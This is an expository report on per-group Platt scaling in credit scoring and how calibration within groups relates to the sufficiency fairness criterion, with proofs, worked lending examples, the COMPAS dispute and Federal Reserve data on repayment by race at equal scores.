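# Per-group Platt scaling and the link between calibration and sufficiency in credit scoring

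## Credit scores, repayment and three group fairness criteria

A credit score is a number that summarises how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders compute it from records of past borrowing and use it to decide whom to approve, how much to lend and at what interest rate. Per-group Platt scaling corrects such a score after a model has produced it. The lender divides past borrowers into groups by a trait such as race, sex or age, and fits a separate curve for each group that converts the score into a probability of repaying. The aim is that, in every group, nine in ten applicants with a predicted 90 percent chance of repaying do repay. This property, called calibration within groups, is very close to sufficiency, one of the three main criteria for judging whether a scoring model treats groups fairly.

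### How a lender builds a score

Credit scoring began in the late 1950s at large retail stores and finance companies, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), and most large American lenders had adopted it by the end of the 1970s. The basic method has changed less than the computers used to carry it out. A model builder takes a sample of past borrowers, sorts them into "goods" and "bads", and looks for facts known at the start of the loan that separate the two groups.

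Credit scoring requires a definition of a bad payer, usually someone with a payment 90 days late. For lending to customers with sound credit, the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank regulator's examination manual whose text dates from 2007, also counts accounts the bank has written off and adverse public records as bad. Equifax's *Product Overview* describes the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, as an indicator of the chance that a consumer falls more than 90 days behind within the next 24 months. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that the company builds the score from two snapshots of the same credit file, taken 24 months apart. The first supplies the predictors, and the second shows whether the person turned out to be a good or a bad payer.

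So "repays" (Y = 1 from here on) means "avoids the bad outcome during the window". A borrower who falls 95 days behind and then repays in full can still count as Y = 0. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls any single yes-or-no measure of this kind an oversimplification, since defaults differ in how much the lender recovers and how long that takes.

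To fit the model, the builder turns the credit file into characteristics, such as the share of available credit in use, and cuts each into ranges. According to the Federal Reserve Board, a typical model keeps eight to fifteen characteristics. A logistic regression then finds a weight for each range. It treats the log-odds of repaying, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of repaying, as a sum of these weights. The builder tests the model on borrowers held back from the fitting and converts the log-odds into points, which must keep borrowers in the same order. If 600 points mean odds of 19 to 1 (a 95 percent chance of repaying) and every 20 points double the odds, then 620 points mean odds of 38 to 1, or about 97 percent.

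Many scoring systems fit more than one such model. At the time of the Board's report, the classic FICO score had ten "scorecards", each fitted to a different part of the population, such as people with serious blemishes on their record. Credit scoring has therefore long treated subpopulations separately, but per-group Platt scaling defines them by a different kind of trait.

Banks lend to applicants who score above a cut-off and reject those below it, though some banks send middling scores to a human reviewer. Lowering the cut-off brings in more customers and more losses, and each bank decides how to balance the two. The Board reproduced figures from Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, showing that about 40 percent of new accounts went bad among people scoring below 520, compared with less than 1 percent among people scoring 760 or more.

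### Four outcomes and four rates

Take a sensitive group, meaning a set of applicants who share a trait such as race, sex or age. Write A for group membership, S for the score and Ŷ for the decision, with Ŷ = 1 for approval. Suppose the group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 would repay. Its base rate, the share that repays, is 80 percent. An invented cut-off sorts the applicants like this:

| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) | Total |
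|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 700 true positives | 50 false positives | 750 |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 100 false negatives | 150 true negatives | 250 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Two of the usual rates start from what the applicant would have done:

- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of would-be repayers who get the loan: 700 of 800, or 87.5 percent.
- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of would-be defaulters who get it: 50 of 200, or 25 percent.

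The other two start from what the lender decided:

- The positive predictive value (PPV), P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the share of approved applicants who repay: 700 of 750, or about 93 percent.
- The false omission rate (FOR), P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0), is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid: 100 of 250, or 40 percent.

In real lending, nobody observes the "refused" row, because people without a loan have nothing to repay. Lenders fill it in using assumptions, which is called reject inference.

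Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, point out that a false negative denies the applicant an opportunity, while a false positive leaves the applicant in debt and with worse access to credit later. An approval is therefore not always a benefit to the applicant.

Here a positive is always a borrower who repays, or whom the lender expects to repay. Much of the credit literature instead takes default as the "positive" class, because default is the event that a risk model is built to detect. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) is a recent example. Under that convention a false positive is a good borrower whom the lender turns away, and the names of the two error rates are swapped. The same 1,000 applicants then have a false positive rate of 12.5 percent (100 of 800) and a false negative rate of 25 percent.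 PPV becomes the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, here 60 percent. *Classification* calls the switch a frequent source of confusion, but its credit case study describes the false positive rate as predicted negative performance given positive performance, which is the false negative rate by the chapter's earlier definitions.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness between groups. Most reduce to three criteria, each of which requires certain variables to be independent. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

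Independence, the simplest criterion, requires the score S to be independent of group membership A (S ⊥ A). The score then has the same distribution in every group, so any common cut-off approves the same share of each group, such as women and men. The criterion does not depend on who repays. Kozodoi and colleagues note that if base rates differ between groups, equal approval rates mean that one group has more defaults.

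Separation requires the score to be independent of group given the outcome (S ⊥ A | Y). Among people who would repay, the score has the same distribution in every group, and the same holds among people who would default. Lending decisions satisfy separation when true positive rates and false positive rates are equal across groups. A woman who would repay is then as likely to get the loan as a man who would repay, and the same is true of women and men who would default. Approval rates may still differ, because the groups may contain different shares of repayers.

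Sufficiency reverses the condition and requires Y ⊥ A | S, which means that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the same for every group a at each score s. A woman and a man with the same score are then equally likely to repay, so a lender who knows the score learns nothing more about repayment from the applicant's sex. Banks often group similar scores into risk classes, and *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024) applies the criterion to these classes by requiring that every group repay at the same rate within each one.

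*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) and earlier work prove that when base rates differ between groups, no score can satisfy any two of the three fairness criteria, except in degenerate cases such as a perfect or a useless score. Outside those cases, a score that satisfies sufficiency therefore violates the other two criteria.

Papers also use the word "sufficiency" differently, which makes them hard to compare. Some apply it to the score, as above, and others to the yes-or-no decision. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) applies it to the decision, requiring the share of repayers among applicants who receive the same decision to be equal across groups. This means equal PPV and equal FOR, a condition called predictive parity. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) treats PPV parity and FOR parity as separate measures, and Kozodoi and colleagues look only at PPV. In the example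 above, a lender could match the PPV of 93 percent in a second group and still turn away many more good borrowers there. This report uses "predictive parity" to mean both equalities. A score can satisfy sufficiency even if decisions made by applying a cut-off to it do not satisfy predictive parity.

### Calibration and the calibration curve

None of the three criteria requires the score to be a probability. A FICO score of 700 could satisfy sufficiency perfectly well. Calibration adds that requirement. A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if, for every value s,

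P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s.

Among all applicants with a score of 0.9, in other words, 90 percent repay. This is a fact about the whole set of people with that score, and *Classification* cautions against reading it as the chance of any one of them. Nor does it have to hold inside smaller sets. Imagine two groups with equally many applicants at 0.9, one repaying at 95 percent and the other at 85. The score is calibrated at that value overall and wrong for both groups. Group calibration rules this out by imposing the condition in each group separately:

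P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every group a.

Any score that meets this condition satisfies sufficiency, since the right-hand side does not depend on a.

The standard check is a calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts borrowers into bins by predicted chance of repaying, then plots one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share of repayers on the vertical. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the 45-degree diagonal. The lender was too optimistic about bins whose points fall below the diagonal and too pessimistic about those above it. In an FDIC example of excess optimism, a bank uses a chart to predict 1 bad account in 20 at a certain score, but finds 5. The point for that bin is at 0.95 on the horizontal axis and 0.75 on the vertical.

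When each group has its own curve, curves that lie on top of each other indicate sufficiency, even if they don't follow the diagonal. If they also follow the diagonal, they indicate group calibration. A gap between the curves is the warning sign for fairness, because people from different groups with the same score repay at different rates.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

A score can rank borrowers very well and still be badly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. Squaring every score leaves the AUC unchanged but turns a predicted 90 percent into 81 percent. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) describes two credit models that rank the borrowers in one portfolio identically, both with a Gini coefficient (a rescaled AUC) of 0.59, but assign different probabilities.

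Ordinary scoring practice routinely produces such errors. Bad accounts are scarce, so model builders oversample them. The FDIC mentions samples with at least 1,000 good and 1,000 bad accounts. Suppose that in the real population 19 borrowers repay for each one who defaults, and that the builder samples equal numbers of both. Unless the builder corrects for the sampling, it divides everyone's estimated odds of repaying by 19, so a borrower with a 95 percent chance of repaying (odds of 19 to 1) appears to have a 50 percent chance. The ranking of borrowers does not change. Scores can go wrong in much the same way when a lender takes them from another population or keeps using them after the economy has turned.

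*CredWise* (2026) tested a credit-default model on data from 2018 and found that its raw probabilities missed the observed rates by about 29 percentage points on average. A logistic correction of the finished score cut the gap to about 6 points. Because this kind of calibration keeps the ranking of borrowers the same, it does not improve the score's ability to tell them apart. The Brier score, which is the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, fell from 0.216 to 0.127. Giving every borrower the average default probability scores 0.133, so the raw probabilities were worse than this baseline and the corrected ones were only about 4 percent better.

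In *Development and Validation of Credit-Scoring Models*, Glennon, Kiefer and colleagues (2007) built models for bank cards from a US regulator's database. They found that standard industry methods ranked borrowers robustly but were likely to fail at estimating default probabilities, for individuals or for groups. Ten years later, *Approaches for credit scorecard calibration* (2017) still described calibration as often overlooked.

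One reason for the neglect is that lenders can do much with a ranking alone. They use the order of borrowers to assign rating classes, which determine interest rates and fees. But setting the rate for each class requires a probability of default. If a lender would lose 60 percent of a $10,000 loan in a default, the expected loss is $300 at a default risk of 5 percent and $1,500 at 25 percent. A $500 charge to cover losses would exceed the expected loss by $200 in the first case and fall $1,000 short in the second. Lenders use the same calculation for provisioning, which means setting aside money for expected losses. Hall therefore argues in *Goodness-of-fit for discrete-choice models of borrower default* that ranking statistics cannot reveal that a default model is seriously misspecified, and recommends comparing predicted with actual default rates segment by segment.

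If the segments are sensitive groups, that comparison is a fairness test. Suppose that among borrowers with the same score, 5 percent default in one group and 25 percent in the other. Charging both groups the same price then overcharges the first and undercharges the second, even if the score ranks the members of each group perfectly.

### Where a correction can enter

A lender who finds such a gap can intervene at three points.

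Pre-processing changes the training data before the lender trains a model, typically by removing the correlation between the predictors and the sensitive trait. The change affects any model later trained on that data. However, altering the data is sometimes impractical or impossible.

In-processing optimizes the model for both a fairness criterion and accuracy during training. Handling both goals together gives it the best chance of keeping the score useful. But it needs full access to the data and the training process, and many of these methods work only in narrow settings, such as those with a single sensitive trait. Kozodoi and colleagues add that banks face a further obstacle, because changing a risk model may require a regulator's approval and be expensive.

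Post-processing corrects a model's output without changing the model. It works on any score, including one the lender bought from a credit bureau and cannot inspect. This suits how banks check their models, since Hurlin and colleagues observe that validation teams generally take the model as given. However, post-processing is often less effective than the alternatives and can substantially reduce accuracy. Many of these methods also explicitly treat applicants according to their group, which is the common objection to them.

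Per-group Platt scaling is a post-processing method of this kind. It needs only the finished score, the group and the repayment records of past borrowers, and it returns a new score that the lender can read as a probability.

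## Why calibration within each group amounts to sufficiency

Per-group Platt scaling is meant to calibrate scores, but Kozodoi and colleagues list it among the methods for achieving sufficiency. They rely on a short proof in *Classification* that the two properties are the same except for how the lender labels the scores.

### The proof in both directions

Calibration within groups means that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every group a, so people with the same score s repay at the same rate whatever their group. Since Y takes only two values, they also default at the same rate, so calibration within groups implies sufficiency.

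The way back takes an extra step, because a score that satisfies sufficiency need not be a probability. Sufficiency does guarantee that all groups share one repayment rate at each score s. Call that rate r(s):

r(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a), the same for every group a.

Now rename each score by its repayment rate, so that an applicant who had score s gets the new score T = r(s). The new score is calibrated within every group:

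P(Y = 1 | T = t, A = a) = t.

If only one old score has the repayment rate t, the people at T = t are the same people who had that score, so their repayment rate is still t. If several old scores have that rate, the renaming merges them. Group a's repayment rate at T = t is then a weighted average of r(s) over the merged scores, where the weights are the shares of the group's members at each one. Every r(s) in the average equals t, so the average is t whatever the weights. The proof depends on this averaging step, which *Classification* leaves to the reader.

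Suppose that scores of 640 and 650 both mean an 80 percent chance of repaying. Group A has 100 applicants at 640 and 300 at 650, while group B has 300 at 640 and 100 at 650. Replacing each score with its repayment probability gives all 800 applicants a score of 0.8, and 320 of 400 repay in each group. If the rates were instead 75 percent at 640 and 85 percent at 650, merging the two scores would put 330 repayers in group A but only 310 in group B under the same score. A cut-off generally breaks sufficiency for the same reason, because it merges all scores into two classes.

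The renaming uses one function for everybody, so a lender can apply it without knowing anyone's group. That works only because the score satisfied sufficiency to begin with. If group A repays at 85 percent and group B at 75 percent among applicants with 650 points, a new name for 650 keeps the same people together and leaves the gap open. (Merging 650 with other scores could close it, but only if opposite gaps happened to cancel.) The lender then needs a separate function for each group:

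r_a(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a).

The averaging argument still holds within each group, so the score r_a(s) is calibrated by group and therefore satisfies sufficiency. Per-group Platt scaling estimates each r_a with a logistic curve. The proof's guarantee applies to these estimates only to the extent that the true r_a is logistic and the lender has enough data to fit it.

Sufficiency does not require a higher score to mean a better risk. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) give the extreme example of subtracting everyone's true probability from one. The resulting score satisfies sufficiency but ranks everybody in reverse. The renaming restores the correct order by turning 0.1 back into 0.9.

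### What each condition adds

Each row of this table describes the applicants at one invented score value, half of them from group A and half from group B.

| Score | Group A repays | Group B repays | Calibrated overall | Sufficient | Calibrated by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 650 points | 80% | 80% | No | Yes | No |
| 0.8 | 85% | 75% | Yes | No | No |
| 0.8 | 80% | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

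In the top row, a score of 650 corresponds to the same probability in every group, but it is not itself a probability. A lender who learns that this probability is 0.8 can replace 650 with 0.8, which gives the bottom row.

Renaming the scores doesn't help in the middle row, because applicants with the same score repay at different rates in the two groups. If each group has 500 applicants at 0.8, then 425 (85%) repay in group A and 375 (75%) in group B, for a total of 800 out of 1,000. A lender who plots only the overall calibration curve will see a point exactly on the diagonal.

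*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) describes group calibration as a combination of ordinary calibration and a lack of dependence on the group. This is correct because sufficiency makes each group's repayment rate at score s equal to the overall rate at s, and ordinary calibration makes that overall rate equal to s.

The literature uses these names inconsistently. Corbett-Davies and Goel use "calibration" to mean sufficiency. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden also requires the repayment rate to equal the score, and mentions the weaker version in a footnote. The choice of definition rarely matters for fairness between groups, because scores that meet the weaker definition can be renamed to meet the stronger one. It matters for setting prices, which requires actual probabilities.

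### Score values that only one group receives

If nobody in group B scores 0.95, the repayment rate of group B at 0.95 does not exist. Both conditions therefore apply only at values that a group actually receives. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* writes this restriction into its definition and has an example that shows why it matters. In terms of loans, it has two groups of 50 applicants, with 40 repayers in group 1 and 10 in group 2. A model sorts them as follows:

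| Score | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40/42, about 0.95 | 42 applicants, 40 repay | None |
| 10/18, about 0.56 | None | 18 applicants, 10 repay |
| 0 | 8 applicants, none repay | 32 applicants, none repay |

The score is calibrated within both groups. But 0 is the only score that occurs in both, so sufficiency only requires their repayment rates to match there, and they do because none of those applicants repay. Only one group has applicants who score 0.95, so sufficiency places no constraint on their repayment rate. If only 30 of these 42 applicants repaid, sufficiency would still hold, but calibration within the group would fail because the repayment rate would be about 71 percent instead of 95 percent.

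The proof needs a small repair. *Classification* takes all the repayment rates from one fixed group, which assumes that every score occurs in that group. We can instead take each rate from any group in which that score occurs, and the rest of the proof still holds.

Score values that occur in only one group also matter in practice. Per-group Platt scaling passes each group's scores through a separate curve, so a score of 650 may become 0.85 in one group and 0.75 in another. To compare the groups afterwards, an analyst has to sort the new scores into bins and treat nearby values as equal.

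### Cleary's regression test

The idea behind sufficiency is about half a century older than the current debate about algorithms. In 1966 and 1968 the psychometrician T. Anne Cleary published studies of whether the SAT, an American college admission test, was biased as a predictor of Black and white students' grades at integrated colleges. Her criterion, as *Classification* describes it, asks whether knowing a student's group improves a straight-line prediction of the outcome from the test score. In symbols, fit

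grade = α + β × score + γ × group

and check whether γ is zero. If it is not, a line fitted to the scores alone predicts grades that are too high for one group and too low for the other.

Cleary's test is weaker than sufficiency because it compares only the fitted lines. For example, a credit score might have three values, with equally many applicants from both groups at each. Group A's repayment rates are 70, 80 and 90 percent, and group B's are 72, 76 and 92 percent. The best straight line is the same for both groups, so γ is zero and the score passes. But at the middle value their repayment rates differ by four percentage points, which violates sufficiency.

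*Classification* adds that sufficiency implies Cleary's criterion. The implication is guaranteed only if the relationship between score and outcome is linear. If it is curved, and one group has mostly middling scores while the other has mostly extreme ones, γ can differ from zero even when both groups lie on the same curve. The test then indicates bias although sufficiency holds.

Other criteria from the same period came close to the modern ones. In 1971, Einhorn and Bass proposed equal precision (equal PPV) for employment tests. That same year, Darlington set out four criteria, including a relaxed form of sufficiency, and argued that they conflict except in degenerate cases. Machine learning researchers rediscovered much of this work decades later.

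The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. After the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias in 2016, its maker, Northpointe, defended it partly by arguing that its scores were calibrated within each group. Data from Broward County, Florida, support this defence for race. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) reports that among defendants with a score of seven, 60 percent of white and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended. Strictly speaking, this property is sufficiency rather than calibration, because a COMPAS score of seven is not a probability.

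The same scores fail the test when the groups are women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of the women who scored seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five.

### What a calibrated score can hide

If every applicant's score is their group's base rate of repayment, the scores are perfectly calibrated within each group but do not distinguish between members of the same group. For example, if 80 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B repay, everyone in A scores 0.8 and everyone in B scores 0.7, so each score equals the repayment rate among the applicants who have it. A lender with a cut-off of 0.75 would approve all of group A and refuse all of group B, including the 70 percent who would have repaid.

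Sufficiency holds trivially because the groups have no scores in common. Baer and colleagues reach the same extreme in a model of job advertising, where a prediction can satisfy sufficiency only by perfectly encoding the user's gender.

More generally, group calibration fixes a group's average score but not the spread of its scores. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* computes the average by multiplying each score s by the share of the group that receives it and adding up the results. Calibration means that a fraction s of the people with score s repay, so the sum is the share of the whole group that repays, which is the base rate. The scores may all equal that average, as above, or be split between zeros and ones, as with a perfect score.

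The base-rate score and the perfect score both pass a calibration test, but their Brier scores differ. In a group with base rate p, a calibrated score with variance v has a Brier score of p(1 − p) − v. If 80 percent of the group repay, this is 0.16 for the base-rate score and zero for the perfect one.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show how a lender could use this freedom to discriminate deliberately. In their example, a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants. Within each zip code, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes where defaults are common. The bank scores people by zip code alone. Black and white applicants with the same score still default equally often, so the score satisfies sufficiency, yet the bank can use it to turn down nearly all Black applicants. The example closely resembles redlining, the now illegal practice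 of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

An invented example shows how much a lender can hide this way. Everyone in Northside has a 95 percent chance of repaying. In Southside, half the applicants in each racial group have a 95 percent chance and the other half have a 65 percent chance. Income and credit history would reveal which half an applicant belongs to. The average chance in Southside is 80 percent, and the lender's cut-off is 90 percent.

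| | 1,000 Black applicants | 1,000 white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Live in Northside | 100 | 800 |
| Live in Southside | 900 | 200 |
| Approved on zip code alone | 100 | 800 |
| Approved on all the information | 550 | 900 |

Both scores are calibrated within both groups. But a bank using the zip-code score rejects 450 Black and 100 white applicants who are as safe as anyone in Northside. The bank also loses their business, which is why Corbett-Davies and Goel call the strategy taste-based discrimination, the economists' term for giving up profit to avoid dealing with a group.

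The trick also works by giving everyone in the favoured group the same score. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, a decision maker wants to release all white defendants but uses the same rule for both races, detaining anyone with at least a 30 percent risk of reoffending. In both groups 20 percent reoffend. He sorts Black defendants carefully into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but labels every white defendant 20 percent. Black and white defendants labelled 20 percent reoffend at the same rate, and the other labels can't be compared across groups because only Black defendants receive them. Yet no white defendant is detained, however dangerous. A lender could likewise give everyone in a favoured group the group's average score and, if that average clears the cut-off, approve its worst risks along with its best.

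The same paper gives a general method, which is to add random noise to one group's true risk scores and then fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the noisy scores. The second step is Platt scaling. The resulting predictions are calibrated and cluster around the group's average. Nobody who sees only the scores and outcomes can tell whether the model had poor information about the group or someone added noise to good information.

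This matters for honest lenders too. Suppose a credit score ranks applicants within one group poorly because they have short credit histories. Per-group Platt scaling will make the probabilities right on average and pull them towards the group's base rate. The calibration curve then looks fine, but good borrowers in that group remain hard to distinguish from bad ones. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* reports no evidence that organisations have discarded information on purpose, but negligence has the same effect. Finding the problem requires looking at the inputs, for instance by checking whether income still predicts repayment among applicants with the same score.

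Calibration within the chosen groups also does not guarantee calibration within other groups. For example, four equally large sets of applicants might all score 0.8, with young women and older men repaying at 70 percent and older women and young men at 90 percent. Women, men, the young and the old would each repay at 80 percent, so the score would be calibrated by sex and by age but ten percentage points too high for young women.

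Writers on fairness often say that a group-calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that a person belongs to many groups, and that no statistical fact makes race or sex the group that determines what the score means for that person. Requiring calibration in every group would remove the ambiguity, but only a perfect predictor could meet that requirement, because the people any other predictor got wrong can themselves be treated as a group.

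That last step proves less for a lender than it seems to, because nobody can identify such a group until the loans have gone bad. An imperfect score can be calibrated in every group that is recognisable from the applicant's data. *Classification* shows that the true repayment probability given those data is calibrated in all of them. But this doesn't undermine Hu's main point that recalibrating by race does not by itself give the score a fixed meaning for a young Black woman.

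### Calibration as a minimum condition

Defenders of calibration can accept all these examples, because they treat it as a necessary condition for fairness, and a score that meets it can still be unfair for other reasons. Hedden reads the whole literature this way. He thinks researchers who speak of "definitions of fairness" cannot mean it literally, and that it is more charitable to take their criteria as proposed necessary conditions. He examines eleven criteria and argues that a plainly fair and optimally accurate predictor can violate all but calibration, even when base rates are equal. He says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary. On this reading, the redlining bank satisfies calibration but violates another condition, such as a rule against ignoring relevant information.

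The reply is logically sound, and Corbett-Davies and Goel hardly disagree with it. They call calibration generally desirable and doubt that a score without it can measure risk at all. They object that it gives only a weak guarantee, which matters once a lender treats calibration as a goal. A lender who fits a curve to each group to pass a calibration test learns little about fairness from passing it. Kozodoi and colleagues think sufficiency is too weak for credit scoring, partly because it allows a lender to reject good borrowers more often in one group than in another.

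Some philosophers deny that calibration is necessary for fairness. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Hu's argument also weakens the case for calibration, because "same meaning" was the usual reason for thinking it necessary. In lending, there is a reason to require calibration that does not depend on what scores mean for individuals, since a lender who sets prices from a miscalibrated score can overcharge a whole group.

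## Whether credit scores are calibrated by group before any correction

Theory suggests that a model trained only to predict repayment will often be roughly calibrated by group without any correction, unless group membership carries information about repayment that the applicant's other data lack. American credit scores seem to be such an exception for race. In a study of more than 25 million people, later delinquency rates among people with the same score differed by up to 22 percentage points between racial groups.

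### Calibration as a by-product of accuracy

X denotes all the data a model uses about an applicant, such as balances, late payments and the age of each account. The best score computable from X is the true repayment rate among people with the same data, P(Y = 1 | X = x), also written E[Y | X]. *Classification* shows that this score is calibrated in every group that X identifies, by the same averaging step that links sufficiency to calibration. For instance, applicants with two credit cards and a score of 0.9 all have data profiles with a repayment rate of 90 percent, so their repayment rate as a group is also 90 percent.

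No lender has this score. X can take more values than there are borrowers, so a model has to approximate the repayment rates from a limited sample. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that a good approximation is also nearly calibrated by group. They compare the learned score S with a benchmark that uses the group as well as the data:

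B(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a).

The excess loss of S is its average prediction loss minus the benchmark's. If the loss is squared error, this is simply the difference between two Brier scores. The theorem limits two averages over all applicants:

- The calibration gap is the average distance between S and P(Y = 1 | S, A), the actual repayment rate among people with that score in the applicant's own group.
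- The sufficiency gap is the average distance between P(Y = 1 | S) and P(Y = 1 | S, A), so it ignores errors that all groups share.

Both satisfy

gap ≤ 4 √(excess loss / κ),

where κ depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared loss.

For squared loss, the calibration gap is at most √(excess loss), a quarter of the published bound. Because B is the true repayment rate given X and A, the excess loss equals the average of (S − B)². Among members of one group who share a score, the actual repayment rate is the average of B, so the calibration error at that score is the average of S − B. Errors in opposite directions cancel in that average, so the calibration gap is no larger than the average of |S − B|, which never exceeds the square root of the average of (S − B)². The sufficiency gap is at most 2√(excess loss), because P(Y = 1 | S) also lies within √(excess loss) of S on average.

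The theorem holds for any score computed from X, however the lender obtained it. It requires a loss function that grows at least as fast as some multiple of squared error and is lowest, on average, at the true probability. Squared loss and the logistic loss used in logistic regression meet both conditions.

The theorem is useful as a guarantee only when the excess loss is very small. Suppose a score's Brier score is 0.0004 worse than the benchmark's. The published bound allows a gap of 8 percentage points, and the sharper argument allows a calibration gap of 2. For a single group, the theorem's bound is 2 √(excess loss / (κ × the group's share of applicants)). If the group makes up 4 percent of applicants, the bound is 20 points, which is too large to be useful. A lender also generally can't calculate the bound for its own score because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the excess loss is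 generally impossible to determine from data. The theorem is a good explanation of why group calibration is common, but it can't show that a particular score is calibrated by group.

The square root is unavoidable in the worst case, so a better theorem would not help much. Liu and colleagues construct problems in which a model fitted to n borrowers has an excess loss of order 1/n but gaps of order 1/√n. For the smallest group, with a share p of the borrowers, the gap can be of order 1/√(pn). Since pn is the number of borrowers in that group, a group of 500 people in a sample of 50,000 can have errors typical of a sample of 500.

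Their experiments look more encouraging. They fitted logistic regressions to the Adult data set, which has 14 features on 48,842 people, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. When the features included race and sex, the score was calibrated for both traits. Without them, calibration was only slightly worse, and the groups' 95 percent confidence intervals still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. Adding training data or features lowered both the loss and the sufficiency gap. *Classification* reports a similar result for a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicted income from American census data. Its calibration curves for three racial groups and for men and women were all close to the diagonal.

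Both tasks predict income from data rich in personal details. Credit scores use only the credit file, without income, address or age, so the data contain less that could stand in for a missing trait. Still, anyone who recommends a correction should worry about the general lesson in *Classification* that sufficiency often holds without being imposed, so imposing it may change little.

### When the data do not reveal the group

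For squared loss, Liu and colleagues split the excess loss into three parts. The first comes from having a limited sample and shrinks as the lender adds borrowers. The second comes from the type of model, since a straight line cannot fit a curved relationship, and shrinks with a more flexible model. The third is the variation in B between groups among applicants with identical data. It measures how much knowing an applicant's group improves the prediction once the lender knows X, and neither more borrowers nor a better model reduces it.

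Suppose every data profile contains equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B, and at one profile 85 percent of A and 75 percent of B repay. The best score that ignores group is 0.8 for everyone with that profile, which is five points too low for A and five too high for B. If the same difference holds at every profile, this part of the excess loss is 0.05², or 0.0025. The calibration gap is exactly its square root, 0.05, and would be the same for a lender with ten million borrowers.

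One might hope to get round this with a cleverer use of the same data, for instance by merging scores until the differences cancel. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that this is sometimes impossible. They use mutual information, written I(A; X), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A and is zero if the two are independent. If

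I(A; X) < I(A; Y),

meaning that the applicant's data reveal less about the group than repayment itself does, then no score computed from X satisfies sufficiency.

The proof counts in two ways what the score and the outcome together reveal about the group:

I(A; S) + I(A; Y | S) = I(A; Y) + I(A; S | Y).

Under sufficiency, the outcome gives no further information about the group once the score is known, so I(A; Y | S) is zero. Since I(A; S | Y) cannot be negative, I(A; S) must be at least as large as I(A; Y). But a score computed from X cannot contain more information about the group than X does. If I(A; X) is less than I(A; Y), no score computed from X can satisfy sufficiency.

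In the extreme case where the inputs X are unrelated to the group, every score computed from them satisfies independence and so cannot satisfy sufficiency when base rates differ between groups.

The condition is enough to rule out sufficiency, but sufficiency can fail without it. Benger and Ligett also simulate a case in which the data do not capture the whole link between group and repayment, yet some score satisfies sufficiency. They do not test credit files. Average credit scores differ so much by race that race may well be easier to infer from the files than from repayment. If so, the theorem does not settle whether some race-blind score could satisfy sufficiency.

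This result also applies to corrections made after scoring. If the score contains less information about the group than repayment does, no function of the score alone can restore sufficiency, including a single Platt curve for all borrowers. Per-group Platt scaling does not meet the theorem's condition, because its inputs include the group itself.

### Repayment by race at the same score

Testing whether credit scores are calibrated by race requires credit records that include race, and these are rare because American law generally forbids lenders to ask about race on applications for credit other than mortgages. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) therefore used a national sample of 301,536 anonymous credit records matched to race, ethnicity and sex in Social Security files. The credit bureau TransUnion drew the records in June 2003 and updated them in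 December 2004.

The researchers converted each credit score to a rank from 0 to 100, so that a score of 50 is the median. On TransUnion's own score, the average was 54.8 for Asian, 54.0 for white, 38.2 for Hispanic and 25.6 for Black people. Testing calibration requires comparing what happened over the next 18 months to people from each group who started with similar scores. The averages alone are not enough, since the groups may differ just as much in repayment. On the Federal Reserve's broadest measure, 28 percent of people were "bad", meaning they fell 90 days behind on an account or acquired a new public record or collection account.

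In every group, people with higher scores had fewer bad outcomes. But at similar scores, serious delinquency was more common among Black people than among other racial groups. Single people and residents of low-income or predominantly Black neighbourhoods also did worse than their scores predicted, while Asian, married and foreign-born people did better. The differences persisted after adjustment for other demographic traits, location and estimated income.

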